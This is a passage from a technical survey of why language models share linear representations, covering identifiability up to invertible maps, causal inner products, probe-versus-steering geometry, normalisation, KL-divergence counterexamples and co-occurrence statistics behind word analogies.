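In the first model, the male-to-female difference is (1, 1) in both languages, and the English-to-French difference is (1, −1) for both genders. The two differences are perpendicular and equally long. In the second model, the male-to-female difference is (3, 1) in both languages, so the parallel pairs are still parallel. But the angle between the male-to-female and English-to-French differences is now 63 degrees, and the male-to-female difference is 2.2 times as long as the other.

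As before, multiplying the embeddings by the inverse transpose of T compensates for this. Here that matrix is S, with rows (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 1). For example, S maps the embedding (3, 1) to (1.5, −0.5), and the four scores are 0, 4, 2 and 6 in both models.

A suitable matrix can give any two non-parallel differences any angle strictly between 0 and 180 degrees, so the raw cosine similarity of two such differences is not identifiable unless something other than the distribution restricts the matrices. The matrices still preserve ratios of lengths along parallel lines, and a vector that lies in the span of others remains in their span after all of them are transformed.

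### An inner product from the vocabulary

Park and colleagues looked for an inner product that reflects the meaning of words. They call two concepts *causally separable* if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Gender and English-to-French are separable because the table has a word for each of the four combinations, but English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't be French and Russian at once. A *causal inner product* makes every pair of separable concepts perpendicular.

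Finding such an inner product directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts. Park and colleagues instead assume that, for a word drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, the value of one concept reveals almost nothing about the value of a separable one. If a random word turns out to be French, for example, this hardly helps to guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. They arrive at

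⟨x, y⟩ = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y,

where x and y are differences between unembeddings, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the unembeddings over the vocabulary. If a matrix T multiplies every unembedding, Σ becomes TΣTᵀ, and

(Tx)ᵀ (TΣTᵀ)⁻¹ (Ty) = xᵀ Tᵀ (Tᵀ)⁻¹ Σ⁻¹ T⁻¹ T y = xᵀ Σ⁻¹ y.

Shifting all the unembeddings by the same vector doesn't matter either, because it leaves the covariance alone.

If the four words in the table are the whole vocabulary, Σ has rows (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5) in the first model, and (2.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) in the second. In both models, the causal inner product of the gender and language differences is 0, and each difference has a squared length of 4. This invariance requires the diversity condition, because without it the arbitrary components of the unembeddings outside 𝓝 also enter Σ and can change the result.

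The assumption about random words determines which concepts are perpendicular, but the inner product still depends on one free scale per concept, d numbers in total. Park and colleagues write that they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1.

Other inner products are also invariant. If C is the covariance matrix of the embeddings over some collection of texts, then xᵀCy is the covariance between two log-odds across those texts, so it depends only on the model's predictions. Under this inner product, gender and language would not be perpendicular if the French texts were mostly about men. Invariance rules out many inner products, including the ordinary one, but choosing the one based on Σ also depends on the assumption about random words. Researchers still use this causal inner product. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026),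 for example, starts from the coordinates in which it becomes the ordinary one.

### Right angles by chance

In LLaMA-2-7B, Park and colleagues found that most pairs of their 27 concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product. The exceptions were mostly between concepts in the same group, such as the ten concepts about verbs or the four language pairs. Capitalisation was also related to every language pair except French and Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest this is because French and Spanish have similar rules for capital letters, while German, for instance, capitalises all nouns.

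However, even unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2-7B. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) object that orthogonal relationships of this kind occur "practically everywhere, even at places they should not".

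Using the inverse covariance makes the problem worse. It is equivalent to *whitening* the unembeddings, which means changing coordinates so that the unembeddings vary equally in every direction. Lee and colleagues note that whitening can make random vectors nearly orthogonal even if the concepts are not causally separable. In the extreme case of only d + 1 tokens in general position, whitening places all the tokens at equal distances from one another, so any two differences with no token in common are exactly perpendicular, whatever the words mean. The effect is weaker in LLaMA-2, which has about eight tokens per dimension.

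Pairs of concepts that are not perpendicular are more informative, but some may also have a trivial explanation. If a, b and c are independent random vectors of equal length, the cosine of b − a and c − a is about one half because both differences contain a. French-to-German and French-to-Spanish would therefore look related if their word lists shared many French words.

The steering results don't provide independent support. Park and colleagues multiplied a concept's direction x by Σ⁻¹ to get a steering vector. Adding Σ⁻¹x to f(s) changes the log-odds for another difference y by xᵀΣ⁻¹y, which is the causal inner product of x and y. Their male-to-female vector raised the log-odds of "queen" over "king" without affecting those of "King" over "king". This confirms their earlier measurement that the inner product of gender and capitalisation is close to zero.

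### Displacements and probes

The factor Σ⁻¹ also converts between a probe's weight vector w and a *displacement* v, which is a difference between two embeddings, such as a steering vector. The two are easy to confuse, but Yao and colleagues stress that they transform differently. If S multiplies all the embeddings, v becomes Sv and w becomes (S⁻¹)ᵀw. Differences between unembeddings transform in the same way as w.

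A probe's weights and an embedding are both lists of d numbers, so a researcher can add one to the other. In the example with four words, adding the male-to-female difference (1, 1) to the first model's embedding (3, 1) raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by 2 and leaves those of "roi" over "king" unchanged. In the second model, the difference is (3, 1) and the embedding is (1.5, −0.5), and adding them raises the two log-odds by 10 and 2. The models made identical predictions before this edit but not after it. If we multiply the difference by Σ⁻¹ before adding it, the two log-odds change by 4 and 0 in both models.

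Yao and colleagues prove that, in two or more dimensions, a rule that turns probes into non-zero displacements consistently in all coordinate systems must use something extra, such as an inner product. Suppose a rule turns the probe (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate, into the displacement (x, y). If we replace the second coordinate with a times the first plus b times the second, where b is not zero, the probe is still (1, 0), so the rule must again give (x, y). But the coordinates of the original displacement become (x, ax + by). The two results agree for every a and every non-zero b only if x and y are both zero.

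*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (Park, Nief and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual practice of adding a probe to an embedding a "type mismatch". It proposes *dual steering*, which adds a multiple of the probe to the average of the unembeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities, then finds the embedding that produces the new average. For small steps, the embedding moves in the direction of the probe multiplied by an inverse covariance, as before, but this covariance is weighted by the next-token probabilities and so changes with the context.

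They prove that dual steering finds the embedding that changes the predictions least among all those with the desired probe reading, where change is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original distribution. In one example, they steered Gemma-3-4B towards third-person verbs after a text that ended in "to build and". Partway through the steering, adding the probe directly gave much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates".

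### Measurements that survive a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues sort common measurements by the largest set of coordinate changes that leaves them unchanged. An affine map multiplies by an invertible matrix and adds a constant vector. A similarity is an affine map that only rotates, reflects, shifts and uniformly rescales the space, and an isometry is a similarity without the rescaling. Each row of the table adds measurements to those in the rows above it.

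| Change of coordinates | Measurements that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible affine map | Exact rank and span of the centred vectors; whether one subspace contains another; dimension of an intersection; canonical correlations between two models |
| Similarities | Cosines and angles between directions; leading principal components (as a subspace); effective rank; nearest neighbours; linear CKA, a score that compares two models' inner products on the same inputs |
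| Isometries | Norms and distances; size of a steering vector; reconstruction error of a learned dictionary of features |

If equivalent models can differ by any invertible matrix, they share only the properties in the first row of the table. A single step can also move an analysis from the first row to a lower one. Canonical correlations are unchanged by any invertible map, but not if the researcher first discards the directions in which the vectors vary least, because a change of coordinates can change which directions those are. Roeder and colleagues discarded such directions when they compared the four sizes of GPT-2.

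Agreement on the measurements in the first row is informative only if there are many more inputs than dimensions. When a model has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, an invertible matrix can usually match its vectors to those of any other model of the same width. Yao and colleagues point out that a similarity score that does not change when vectors are multiplied by an invertible matrix therefore cannot distinguish the models.

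### Normalisation and the output ellipsoid

Two real models may not be able to differ by an arbitrary invertible matrix. Many models, including the Llama models, apply RMSNorm before the output layer. RMSNorm rescales every final vector to length √d, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. If we count these constants as part of the unembeddings, all the embeddings lie on a sphere.

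Suppose that two equivalent models of equal width both have this form and satisfy the diversity condition. The matrix S that connects their embeddings must then preserve the length of every embedding, so

f(s)ᵀ (SᵀS − I) f(s) = 0 for every context s.

If the embeddings are varied enough, this is possible only if SᵀS = I, so S is a rotation or a reflection. The unembeddings then change by the same matrix, up to a constant shift, so angles and lengths are identifiable. The matrix S from the example with four words does not meet this condition, since it sends (3, 1) and (1, 3), which have equal lengths, to vectors of lengths 1.6 and 2.5.

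Carlini and colleagues used this restriction to recover a model's output matrix more precisely, up to a rotation or reflection. Khilar (2026) explains in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* that no amount of output data can remove the remaining ambiguity, because rotating both types of vector together leaves every logit the same. Khilar also added noise to the logits of a 64-dimensional toy model. The number of dimensions could still be recovered when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise. This suggests that angles are harder to determine than the number of dimensions when two models agree only approximately.

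A linear map turns a sphere into an ellipsoid, so each model's logits lie on a different ellipsoid. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) tested whether the ellipsoid identifies which model produced an output. They projected outputs from OLMo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss onto the linear subspace of the model under test. The outputs were always closest, by several orders of magnitude, to the ellipsoid of the model that produced them. The test also distinguished the final version of OLMo 2 from the checkpoint saved just before it, so exact distribution-equivalence is rare even within a single training run.

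The vectors lie slightly inside the sphere because RMSNorm adds a small constant to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero, though the effect shrinks as models get larger. Computing the angles from the outputs alone is also impractical. For Llama 3 8B, Finlayson and colleagues calculate that determining the ellipsoid would require about 8.4 million outputs, and the time to fit it grows with the sixth power of the model's width. They estimate that fitting the ellipsoid for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years.

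Normalisation also weakens the argument that no set of angles is special. LLaMA-2, the model that Park and colleagues studied, uses RMSNorm, so the distribution determines the ordinary inner product in the coordinates where its embeddings lie on a sphere. But causally separable concepts need not be perpendicular in these coordinates, so the angles need not reflect the meaning of words.

### Distances between predictions

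For distances, one can avoid the choice of coordinates altogether by comparing predictions. The *Fisher–Rao distance* between the next-token distributions after two contexts s₁ and s₂ is

2 arccos Σ_y √(p(y | s₁) p(y | s₂)).

The distance between two next-token distributions is zero if they are equal and reaches its maximum, π, if no token has positive probability under both. These distances are the same in equivalent models, even if the models' vectors differ.

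Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared Fisher–Rao distances with distances between internal vectors in ten separately trained models. The models had 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and some were not transformers. For each model, Picozzi ranked pairs of contexts from nearest to farthest, which requires no common vocabulary. The average correlation between models' rankings was 0.88 for Fisher–Rao distances, 0.62 for distances between middle-layer vectors and 0.61 for distances between last-layer vectors. When Picozzi randomly changed the internal coordinates without changing any prediction, agreement between models fell steadily for vector distances but stayed the same for Fisher–Rao distances.

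The high correlation for predictions is unsurprising, since all ten models learned to predict human text. The last layer's correlation of 0.61 could come from the similar predictions together with the normalisation step, or from training methods that favour some coordinates over others. The correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

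## The argument from identifiability to prevalence

Linear structure appears in Llama, Qwen, Gemma and many other models, although no two of them make exactly the same predictions. Marconato and colleagues propose identifiability as a possible explanation. Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. Well-trained models express the same next-token distribution.
2. The linear properties that researchers observe belong to final-layer vectors and lie within the effective subspaces.
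3. The distribution has the regularity that each property requires. For relational linearity, this means that the log-odds of the replies are an affine function of the next-token log-odds before the query.

If all three premises are true, the all-or-none theorem implies that every well-trained model has the observed properties. One premise, that the distribution has the required regularity, is about human text. The other two are about models, and there is evidence against both.

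### Do good models share a distribution?

No distribution scores better on the training objective than the true distribution of the text. So if two models can both express the true distribution, and training brings both to the optimum, they are distribution-equivalent. Marconato and colleagues list several reasons why this may not happen in practice.

One is limited capacity, since a model's width limits the rank of its table of log-odds. A width of one less than the number of tokens would be enough to represent any distribution without zeros, but real models are much narrower and have to approximate. Limited capacity alone does not rule out a shared distribution. Nelson and colleagues note that if we hold the unembeddings fixed, and they satisfy the diversity condition, then each context has a single best embedding, provided that every token has a positive probability in the true distribution.

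In real training, the model also learns the unembeddings, and then several approximations can be equally good. Suppose that the language and the formality of a text matter equally for prediction, that each affects its own pair of tokens, and that all four combinations are equally common. A one-dimensional model then does equally well whether it tracks language or formality, but the two choices lead to different predictions. Combining the two doesn't give a unique solution either, because a model could place formal English at one end of its axis and informal Italian at the other, but informal English and formal Italian would work just as well.

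Another reason is that softmax never gives a token zero probability, whereas in real text some continuations never occur. Suppose there are two tokens, and only one of them can follow a given context. If its score exceeds the other's by 5, the loss is 0.0067, and if it exceeds it by 10, the loss is 0.00005. A larger gap always lowers the loss slightly, so no model is optimal, and two models can have nearly the same loss even though their log-odds in this context are 5 and 10.

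Some contexts never occur either. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained a small transformer on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" and "aabb". No such string begins with "abaa", so the training objective does not constrain how the model completes that prompt. The transformer still completed 43.7% of such prompts so that the whole string had equal numbers of a's and b's. Two other models, given extra training on helpful or misleading completions, reached the same test loss but had very different success rates on these prompts. Reizinger and colleagues therefore attribute the 43.7% to the inductive biases of the network and its training.

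They also prove a version of this for prompts that are merely rare. In a simple statistical model of text, they start with a distribution that can learn a task from examples in the prompt. They then construct another distribution, arbitrarily close to the first in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, that gets the answer wrong when the prompt contains enough examples.

Both results matter for relational linearity because a text followed by a question may be rare in the training data. Two models could then make the same predictions on ordinary text but produce different replies to the question, and a linear relationship between the text and the reply could hold in only one of them.

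Differences in vocabulary cause a more basic problem. One model may have a single token for "easiest", while another builds the word from "eas" and "iest". In the second model, the word's probability is the product of two probabilities from different contexts, so no single inner product gives the log-odds of "easiest" over "easy".

Retraining the same model avoids the vocabulary problem but still doesn't produce equivalent models. Nelson and colleagues compared two runs of Pythia-160M that differed only in their randomness. The best linear map from one run's vectors to the other's had an average error of 13% of the diameter of the space the vectors occupy. They describe this as excellent alignment, and it is much better than chance, but the theorem requires an exact relationship.

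### Close predictions with unrelated vectors

Since the models' predictions are not exactly equal, the argument needs an approximate version of the theorem, in which similar predictions imply nearly linearly related vectors. Whether this is true depends on how one measures the similarity of predictions. Nielsen and colleagues prove that it is false for KL divergence, the measure that corresponds to the training objective.

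A small case of their construction has four tokens, "Rome", "Milan", "Paris" and "Lyon", and four contexts, each of which calls for one of the cities. Every embedding has length 1 and points in the same direction as the unembedding of the right city. Every unembedding has length ρ. Two models place the cities at different angles in the plane:

| | "Rome" | "Milan" | "Paris" | "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
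| First model | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
| Second model | 0° | 180° | 90° | 270° |

After the context that calls for Rome, the scores of the four cities are ρ, 0, −ρ and 0 in the first model, and ρ, −ρ, 0 and 0 in the second. The KL divergence between the models' predictions is the same in all four contexts:

ρ(1 − e^−ρ) / (e^ρ + 2 + e^−ρ).

This is 0.13 for ρ = 3, 0.015 for ρ = 6 and 0.00007 for ρ = 12. The embeddings don't depend on ρ. No linear map turns the first model's embeddings into the second's, because the embeddings for Rome and Paris point in opposite directions in the first model and are perpendicular in the second, and a linear map would keep them opposite.

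The models also differ in their linear properties. In the first, the Italian cities' contexts have the embeddings (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the French ones have (−1, 0) and (0, −1), so the sum of the two coordinates is 1 for Italian cities and −1 for French ones. In the second, the Italian contexts are at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the French ones are at (0, 1) and (0, −1). The midpoint of each pair is the origin, so no straight line separates the countries. A linear probe can therefore classify the country perfectly in the first model but not in the second, however small the KL divergence is.

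This can happen because KL divergence weights each token by its probability. After the context for Rome, the log-odds of "Milan" over "Paris" are ρ in one model and −ρ in the other. The gap between these log-odds grows with ρ, but the probabilities of both tokens shrink much faster.

Nielsen and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions, as long as there are more tokens than dimensions. They also simulated a pair of models built this way and increased the length of the unembeddings from 3 to 18. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings, which is 1 if they are linearly related, stayed at 0.001 or below.

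Something similar happened in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two-dimensional embeddings, and the images of each class formed a cluster. The trucks lay between the cars and the ships in one run, and between the cars and the horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation was only 0.55.

However, the KL divergence between these two networks was about 1.1, which is large. The experiment therefore shows that equally good models can have dissimilar embeddings, but it doesn't show this for models with nearly equal predictions. It also represented ten classes in two dimensions, where a cluster has only two neighbours, so it is unclear whether the result applies to a language model with thousands of dimensions.

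Nielsen and colleagues then define a stricter distance between distributions that does bound the dissimilarity of the vectors. For each token, they take the log-odds relative to the pivot, divide them by their standard deviation across contexts, and measure how much the result varies between the two models. The distance is the largest of these discrepancies over tokens, combined with similar terms for contexts. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the vectors is at most 2dε for models of width d, on a scale where 1 means unrelated.

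For d = 4,096, this bound is only informative if ε is below about 0.0001. The CIFAR-10 networks' distributions were too far apart for it to apply even with d = 2. On a simpler task, classifying points in the plane by their angle, Nielsen and colleagues trained up to 20 networks at each of five hidden-layer widths from 16 to 256. Wider networks had distributions that were closer to each other by this measure and vectors that were more similar, even where the bound was uninformative.

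*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, a follow-up from 2026, uses a simpler measure. It shifts each model's logits to average zero in every context and takes the root mean square distance D between the two models' lists of logits. In the example with four cities, D is √2·ρ, so it rises from 4.2 to 17 while the KL divergence vanishes. For two models of width d, the mean canonical correlation between the embeddings is at least

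1 − D² / (dλ),

where λ is the d-th largest variance of the logits along their principal directions. The guarantee is weak if some direction barely affects the output, as in GPT-2 Small. For models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, λ is zero because the embeddings lie in a plane of d − 1 dimensions, so one would have to treat the constant direction separately.

The paper also proves that a small KL divergence implies a small D if every token has at least some minimum probability τ in every context:

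D² ≤ (4 log(τ)² / τ) × KL divergence.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 23 million. Real models give most tokens far less than the average probability, which makes the factor even larger and the bound useless for them.

If a concept is linear in one model, the best linear probe in the other model has an average KL divergence of at most ½‖A‖²D² from the concept's probabilities, where A contains the weights that express the probe in terms of the logits. Probes with large weights in A are therefore the least certain to carry over, like the probe that multiplied a tiny log-odds difference by 400.

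An experiment with image classifiers shows how much can be lost. The team trained a "teacher" network on synthetic pictures of birds so that both the species and an attribute, such as the colour of the crest, were linearly readable from its embeddings. They then trained "student" networks to imitate only the teacher's species output. Some students minimised the KL divergence, and others minimised one of two measures of the difference between logits.

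| | Accuracy on species | Accuracy of linear probe for attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
| Students trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits (sum of absolute differences) | 92% | 75% |
| Students trained on logits (squared distance) | 92% | 72% |

Guessing would give about 3% on the 33 attributes, so nearly all of the attribute information was no longer linearly accessible in the students trained on KL divergence. But these students did not match the teacher's distribution especially well, and the students trained on logits were closer to it even in KL divergence. The experiment therefore mostly shows what ordinary imitation training fails to achieve, and the team has not yet repeated it with language models.

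Language models seem more exposed to this problem than bird classifiers, because only a few tokens are plausible in most contexts. Ordinary training barely constrains the log-odds between two implausible tokens, yet those log-odds help determine the embedding. Separately trained models nevertheless have more similar vectors than these bounds guarantee. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* suggests that something else contributes to this similarity, such as how networks learn early in training.

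*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) also starts from two models with close logits, but concludes that each input token influences their predictions with nearly the same strength. The proof assumes that this influence changes smoothly with the input and fades with distance.

### The layers where linear structure is clearest

Two models with the same predictions could still differ in their earlier layers, and much of the evidence for linear structure comes from those layers. Lee and colleagues report that probes and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and get worse towards the end. Probes for time and place stop improving about halfway through. For hallucination, refusal, sycophancy and similar traits, one study of a 28-layer model found that probes and steering both worked best at layer 15. The non-linear representations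 in the survey, such as numbers arranged in a spiral, came most often from the last layer.

Some of the evidence meets the premise, such as the word pairs of Park and colleagues and the final-layer probes of Valer and colleagues. The restriction to effective subspaces excludes little in these cases, because most large models have few or no unused dimensions in the final layer. But the truth probes, the Othello board representations and the directions that transfer between Llama, Qwen and Gemma all come from earlier layers.

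To see why the theorem can't cover these layers, suppose that one layer outputs a vector h and the rest of the network computes the prediction G(h). Choose any invertible function φ, linear or not. Replace h with φ(h), and let the rest of the network compute G(φ⁻¹(h′)) from its new input h′. The output is unchanged, since

G(φ⁻¹(φ(h))) = G(h).

This can destroy a linear property. Suppose that the second coordinate of a two-dimensional layer is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and that the first coordinate is −2, 0 or 2 depending on the topic. A probe that reads the second coordinate is always right. Now let φ add the square of the first coordinate to the second:

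| Topic | True, before | True, after | False, before | False, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (−2, 1) | (−2, 5) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 3) |
| Second | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |
| Third | (2, 1) | (2, 5) | (2, −1) | (2, 3) |

After the change, the true statement at (0, 1) lies inside the triangle formed by the three false statements. A linear probe that classified all three as false would have to classify the true one as false too, so no linear probe can classify all six statements correctly. The later layers can still recover the original vectors by subtracting the square. The reverse change makes a non-linear property linear.

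The construction treats the network as a chain of arbitrary functions. A real transformer has a fixed architecture, and its later layers may be unable to compute φ⁻¹ exactly or to learn it. Any guarantee for earlier layers must therefore come from a restriction on the network.

Nelson and colleagues require the later layers to nearly preserve distances. Let g and g′ be the later parts of two networks with the same outputs. If both are invertible, the function that applies g and then g′⁻¹ maps one hidden layer onto the other. This function also nearly preserves distances, so the two layers must roughly agree up to a rotation, a reflection and a shift. The function φ in the example breaks the restriction because it increases the distance between (0, 1) and (2, 1) from 2 to about 4.5.

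But their bound is too loose to settle the matter. It contains a constant that is about 18.8 for a three-dimensional layer and grows with the dimension. If the later layers change distances by at most 1%, the bound in three dimensions allows an error of 2.7 times the diameter of the space that the vectors occupy, so it rules out nothing. It guarantees an error below 10% of the diameter only if the layers change distances by less than about 0.0015%.

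The predicted trend is more useful than the bound. Nelson and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to compress and reconstruct images of handwritten digits, and varied how much the second half of each network could distort distances. Less distortion led to closer agreement between the pair's hidden vectors. The middle layers of transformers may stay aligned for a similar reason, but that would depend on their architecture and training, which the next-token distribution does not determine.

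### Common properties without a guarantee

Marconato and colleagues also consider a stronger hypothesis, that any linear property found in model after model must be one that all equivalent models share. They find a possible counterexample in plots made with *principal component analysis* (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers often plot vectors along the first two of these directions, and often see parallel differences between vectors.

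The theorem only guarantees that differences stay parallel within the effective subspaces. For example, suppose the unembeddings of "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" form a parallelogram in the first two coordinates, and a third coordinate is zero in every embedding. The unembeddings can then have any third coordinate without affecting the predictions. If these values are random between −100 and 100, they account for nearly all the variation, so the first principal component is almost exactly the third coordinate. A PCA plot then shows random noise along its main axis instead of the parallelogram.

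Since real plots show parallel lines, Marconato and colleagues conclude that such distortions are small in trained models. Their two examples are not clean tests of this. One is a 2013 plot of word vectors from a model that predicted nearby words rather than the next one, and the other is from Marks and Tegmark, who mostly studied middle layers. The theorem guarantees nothing about middle layers, so the parallel lines there need an explanation even more.

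Marconato and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The first is that developers choose a width at which the diversity condition happens to hold. Equivalent models of that width then differ only by an invertible matrix, which keeps parallel lines parallel in the whole space. Rank measurements by Carlini and colleagues support this explanation.

This would be enough if the differences were exactly parallel, because a PCA plot is a linear projection and also keeps parallel lines parallel. But real differences are only approximately parallel, and an invertible matrix can magnify the angle between them. Suppose two differences are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), which are less than one degree apart. Multiplying the second coordinate of every unembedding by 1,000 and dividing the second coordinate of every embedding by 1,000 gives an equivalent model, but the differences become (1, 0) and (1, 10),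 which are 84 degrees apart. The diversity condition alone therefore can't explain why approximately parallel differences look parallel in so many models.

The second explanation is that the architecture or the training method favours some equivalent models over others. Normalisation before the output layer can have this effect. In models with RMSNorm, it can restrict the allowed matrices to rotations and reflections, which would rule out the stretching in this example. Training may also favour some of the remaining models.

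A model's unused directions can matter in practice. Some language models feed their internal vectors back as input instead of choosing a token at each step. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) points out that a model with optimal token probabilities can still drift in directions that don't affect those probabilities. A low next-token loss therefore doesn't guarantee that feeding the vectors back will work.

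The stronger hypothesis also conflicts with the transfer experiments. Directions for truth and sentiment correspond across the middle layers of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, though even equal predictions would not guarantee this. So a property can be common without being identifiable, and something other than the distribution must then help to produce it.

### Why models agree and why the property exists

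Even if every model had exactly the same distribution, the theorem would explain only why the models agree about a linear property, not why they have it rather than lack it. Marconato and colleagues describe this as the difference between the ubiquity of linear properties and their origins, and they study only ubiquity.

In the earlier example with an instruction to lie, the query was linear for the distribution that ignored the instruction but not for the one that followed it. The theorem applied equally to both, so it does not make the linear case more likely.

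Identifiability also implies that equivalent models share non-linear structure. Suppose that the final vectors for the seven days of the week lie on a circle in a model that satisfies the diversity condition. An invertible matrix turns a circle into an ellipse, so the days lie on an ellipse, never on a straight line, in every equivalent model of the same width. If all language models represented every concept this way, that would be as consistent with the theorem as the linear structure that researchers find.

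An explanation of why linear properties exist might not explain why models agree either. A training method could favour linear representations so strongly that every model had a truth direction, but one model's direction might detect true statements while another's detected commonly believed ones. Showing agreement requires transferring a probe from one model to another, as Sadeghi and Becker did.

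If shared distributions are the main reason for the agreement, then models should also fail to be linear on the same queries. The final-layer probes of Valer and colleagues allow a small test of this. For questions about tense, the probe matched the replies of Llama-3.1-8B much more closely than those of Gemma-2-2B. Within 𝓜, the distribution and the texts determine how well the best linear probe can do, so either the two models' predictions differ in a way that affects whether tense is linear, or the Gemma probe was a poor fit.

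## Linear regularities in the distribution of text

If models share linear properties because they share distributions, the distribution of text must contain corresponding regularities. They are easiest to look for in word embeddings such as word2vec and GloVe, which learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. One can work out which statistics make differences between these embeddings parallel, then check whether next-token log-odds follow the same pattern.

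### Ratios of co-occurrence

Let p(c | w) be the probability that a word near w is c. The *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) of the two words is

PMI(w, c) = log [p(c | w) / p(c)],

which is positive if c is more common near w than elsewhere. word2vec gives each word one vector as the centre of a window of text and another as a neighbour. Levy and Goldberg showed in 2014 that its training objective is at its optimum when the inner product of w's centre vector and c's neighbour vector equals PMI(w, c) minus a constant.

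An invented example with three neighbouring words shows where parallel differences come from. Each number is p(c | w) / p(c), so a value of 0.5 for "she" given "man" means that "she" is half as common near "man" as in the text overall.

| Neighbour | "man" | "woman" | "king" | "queen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "she" | 1/2 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 |
| "beard" | 8 | 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| "throne" | 1/2 | 1/2 | 16 | 16 |

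Going from "man" to "woman" multiplies the three numbers by 8, 1/8 and 1, and so does going from "king" to "queen". PMI takes logarithms, so equal ratios become equal differences. In base 2, the columns for "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" become (−1, 3, −1), (2, 0, −1), (−2, 2, 4) and (1, −1, 4). Both male-to-female differences are (3, −3, 0), so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is exactly "queen".

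Real word vectors have a few hundred coordinates instead of one per neighbour, and real ratios match only roughly. *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings* (Arora et al., 2016) proposes an explanation for why analogies still work. In its model, a topic vector drifts slowly through space, and each word appears with probability proportional to the exponential of its inner product with the topic vector. If the word vectors are spread evenly in all directions, the PMI of two words is proportional to the inner product of their vectors, and small mismatches in the ratios have little effect on analogies.

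The even spread is a strong assumption. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) points out that an even spread would give the PMI table a set of identical eigenvalues, whereas the eigenvalues measured on Wikipedia vary widely. The model also uses the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) objects that the PMI table could then have no negative eigenvalues, but it does have them for typical text.

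Allen and Hospedales avoid both assumptions by defining a *paraphrase*. "King" paraphrases the pair "man" and "royal" if the words near "king" have nearly the same distribution as the words near "man" and "royal" together. Bayes' rule gives, for every neighbour c,

PMI(king, c) = PMI(man, c) + PMI(royal, c) + ρ(c) + σ(c) − τ.

The first error term, ρ(c), is the logarithm of p(c | king) / p(c | man, royal), so it is zero if the paraphrase is perfect. If "crown" is twice as common near "king" as near the pair, ρ is about 0.69 for "crown". The other two terms, τ and σ, are zero if "man" and "royal" occur independently of each other, overall for τ and near c for σ.

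If "king" paraphrases "man" and "royal", and "queen" paraphrases "woman" and "royal", then "king" minus "man" and "queen" minus "woman" both equal the column for "royal" plus errors. The analogy is more accurate when those errors are small or similar to each other. A linear projection to fewer dimensions preserves this relationship, but word2vec compresses the table non-linearly, so Allen and Hospedales have to assume that the compression approximately preserves sums.

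### Attributes and symmetries

The paraphrase argument gives a condition under which an analogy works but doesn't explain why so many words satisfy it. Korchinski and colleagues derive the condition from a model in which each word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute affects co-occurrence independently. In the simplest case, agreeing on attribute k multiplies the rate at which two words co-occur by 1 + s_k, and disagreeing multiplies it by 1 − s_k.

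Changing only a word's gender changes only the gender factor, whatever the word's other attributes, so the co-occurrence ratios match exactly. The logarithm turns the product of these factors into a sum with one term per attribute. Eight binary attributes give 256 words, but their 256 × 256 PMI table has rank at most 9. The word vectors built from it are affine functions of the attributes, so every analogy is exact.

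Without the logarithm, the table also contains patterns for products of attributes, which spoil the analogies once the vectors have enough dimensions to include them. Korchinski and colleagues checked this on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and a benchmark of 19,544 analogies. Vectors built from the logarithm were more accurate on the analogies, and their accuracy levelled off as dimensions were added.

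The model also explains why analogies still hold even when every co-occurrence of a masculine word with its feminine counterpart, such as "king" with "queen", is deleted from the corpus. Gender affects how these words co-occur with thousands of others, so deleting those pairs has little effect.

Many concepts have more than two values. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) studied words that lie along a continuum, such as months, years and places. They found that the association between two months in text depends mainly on the time between them, so March and May are associated about as strongly as June and August. This property is called *translation symmetry*, because shifting both words by the same amount leaves their association unchanged.

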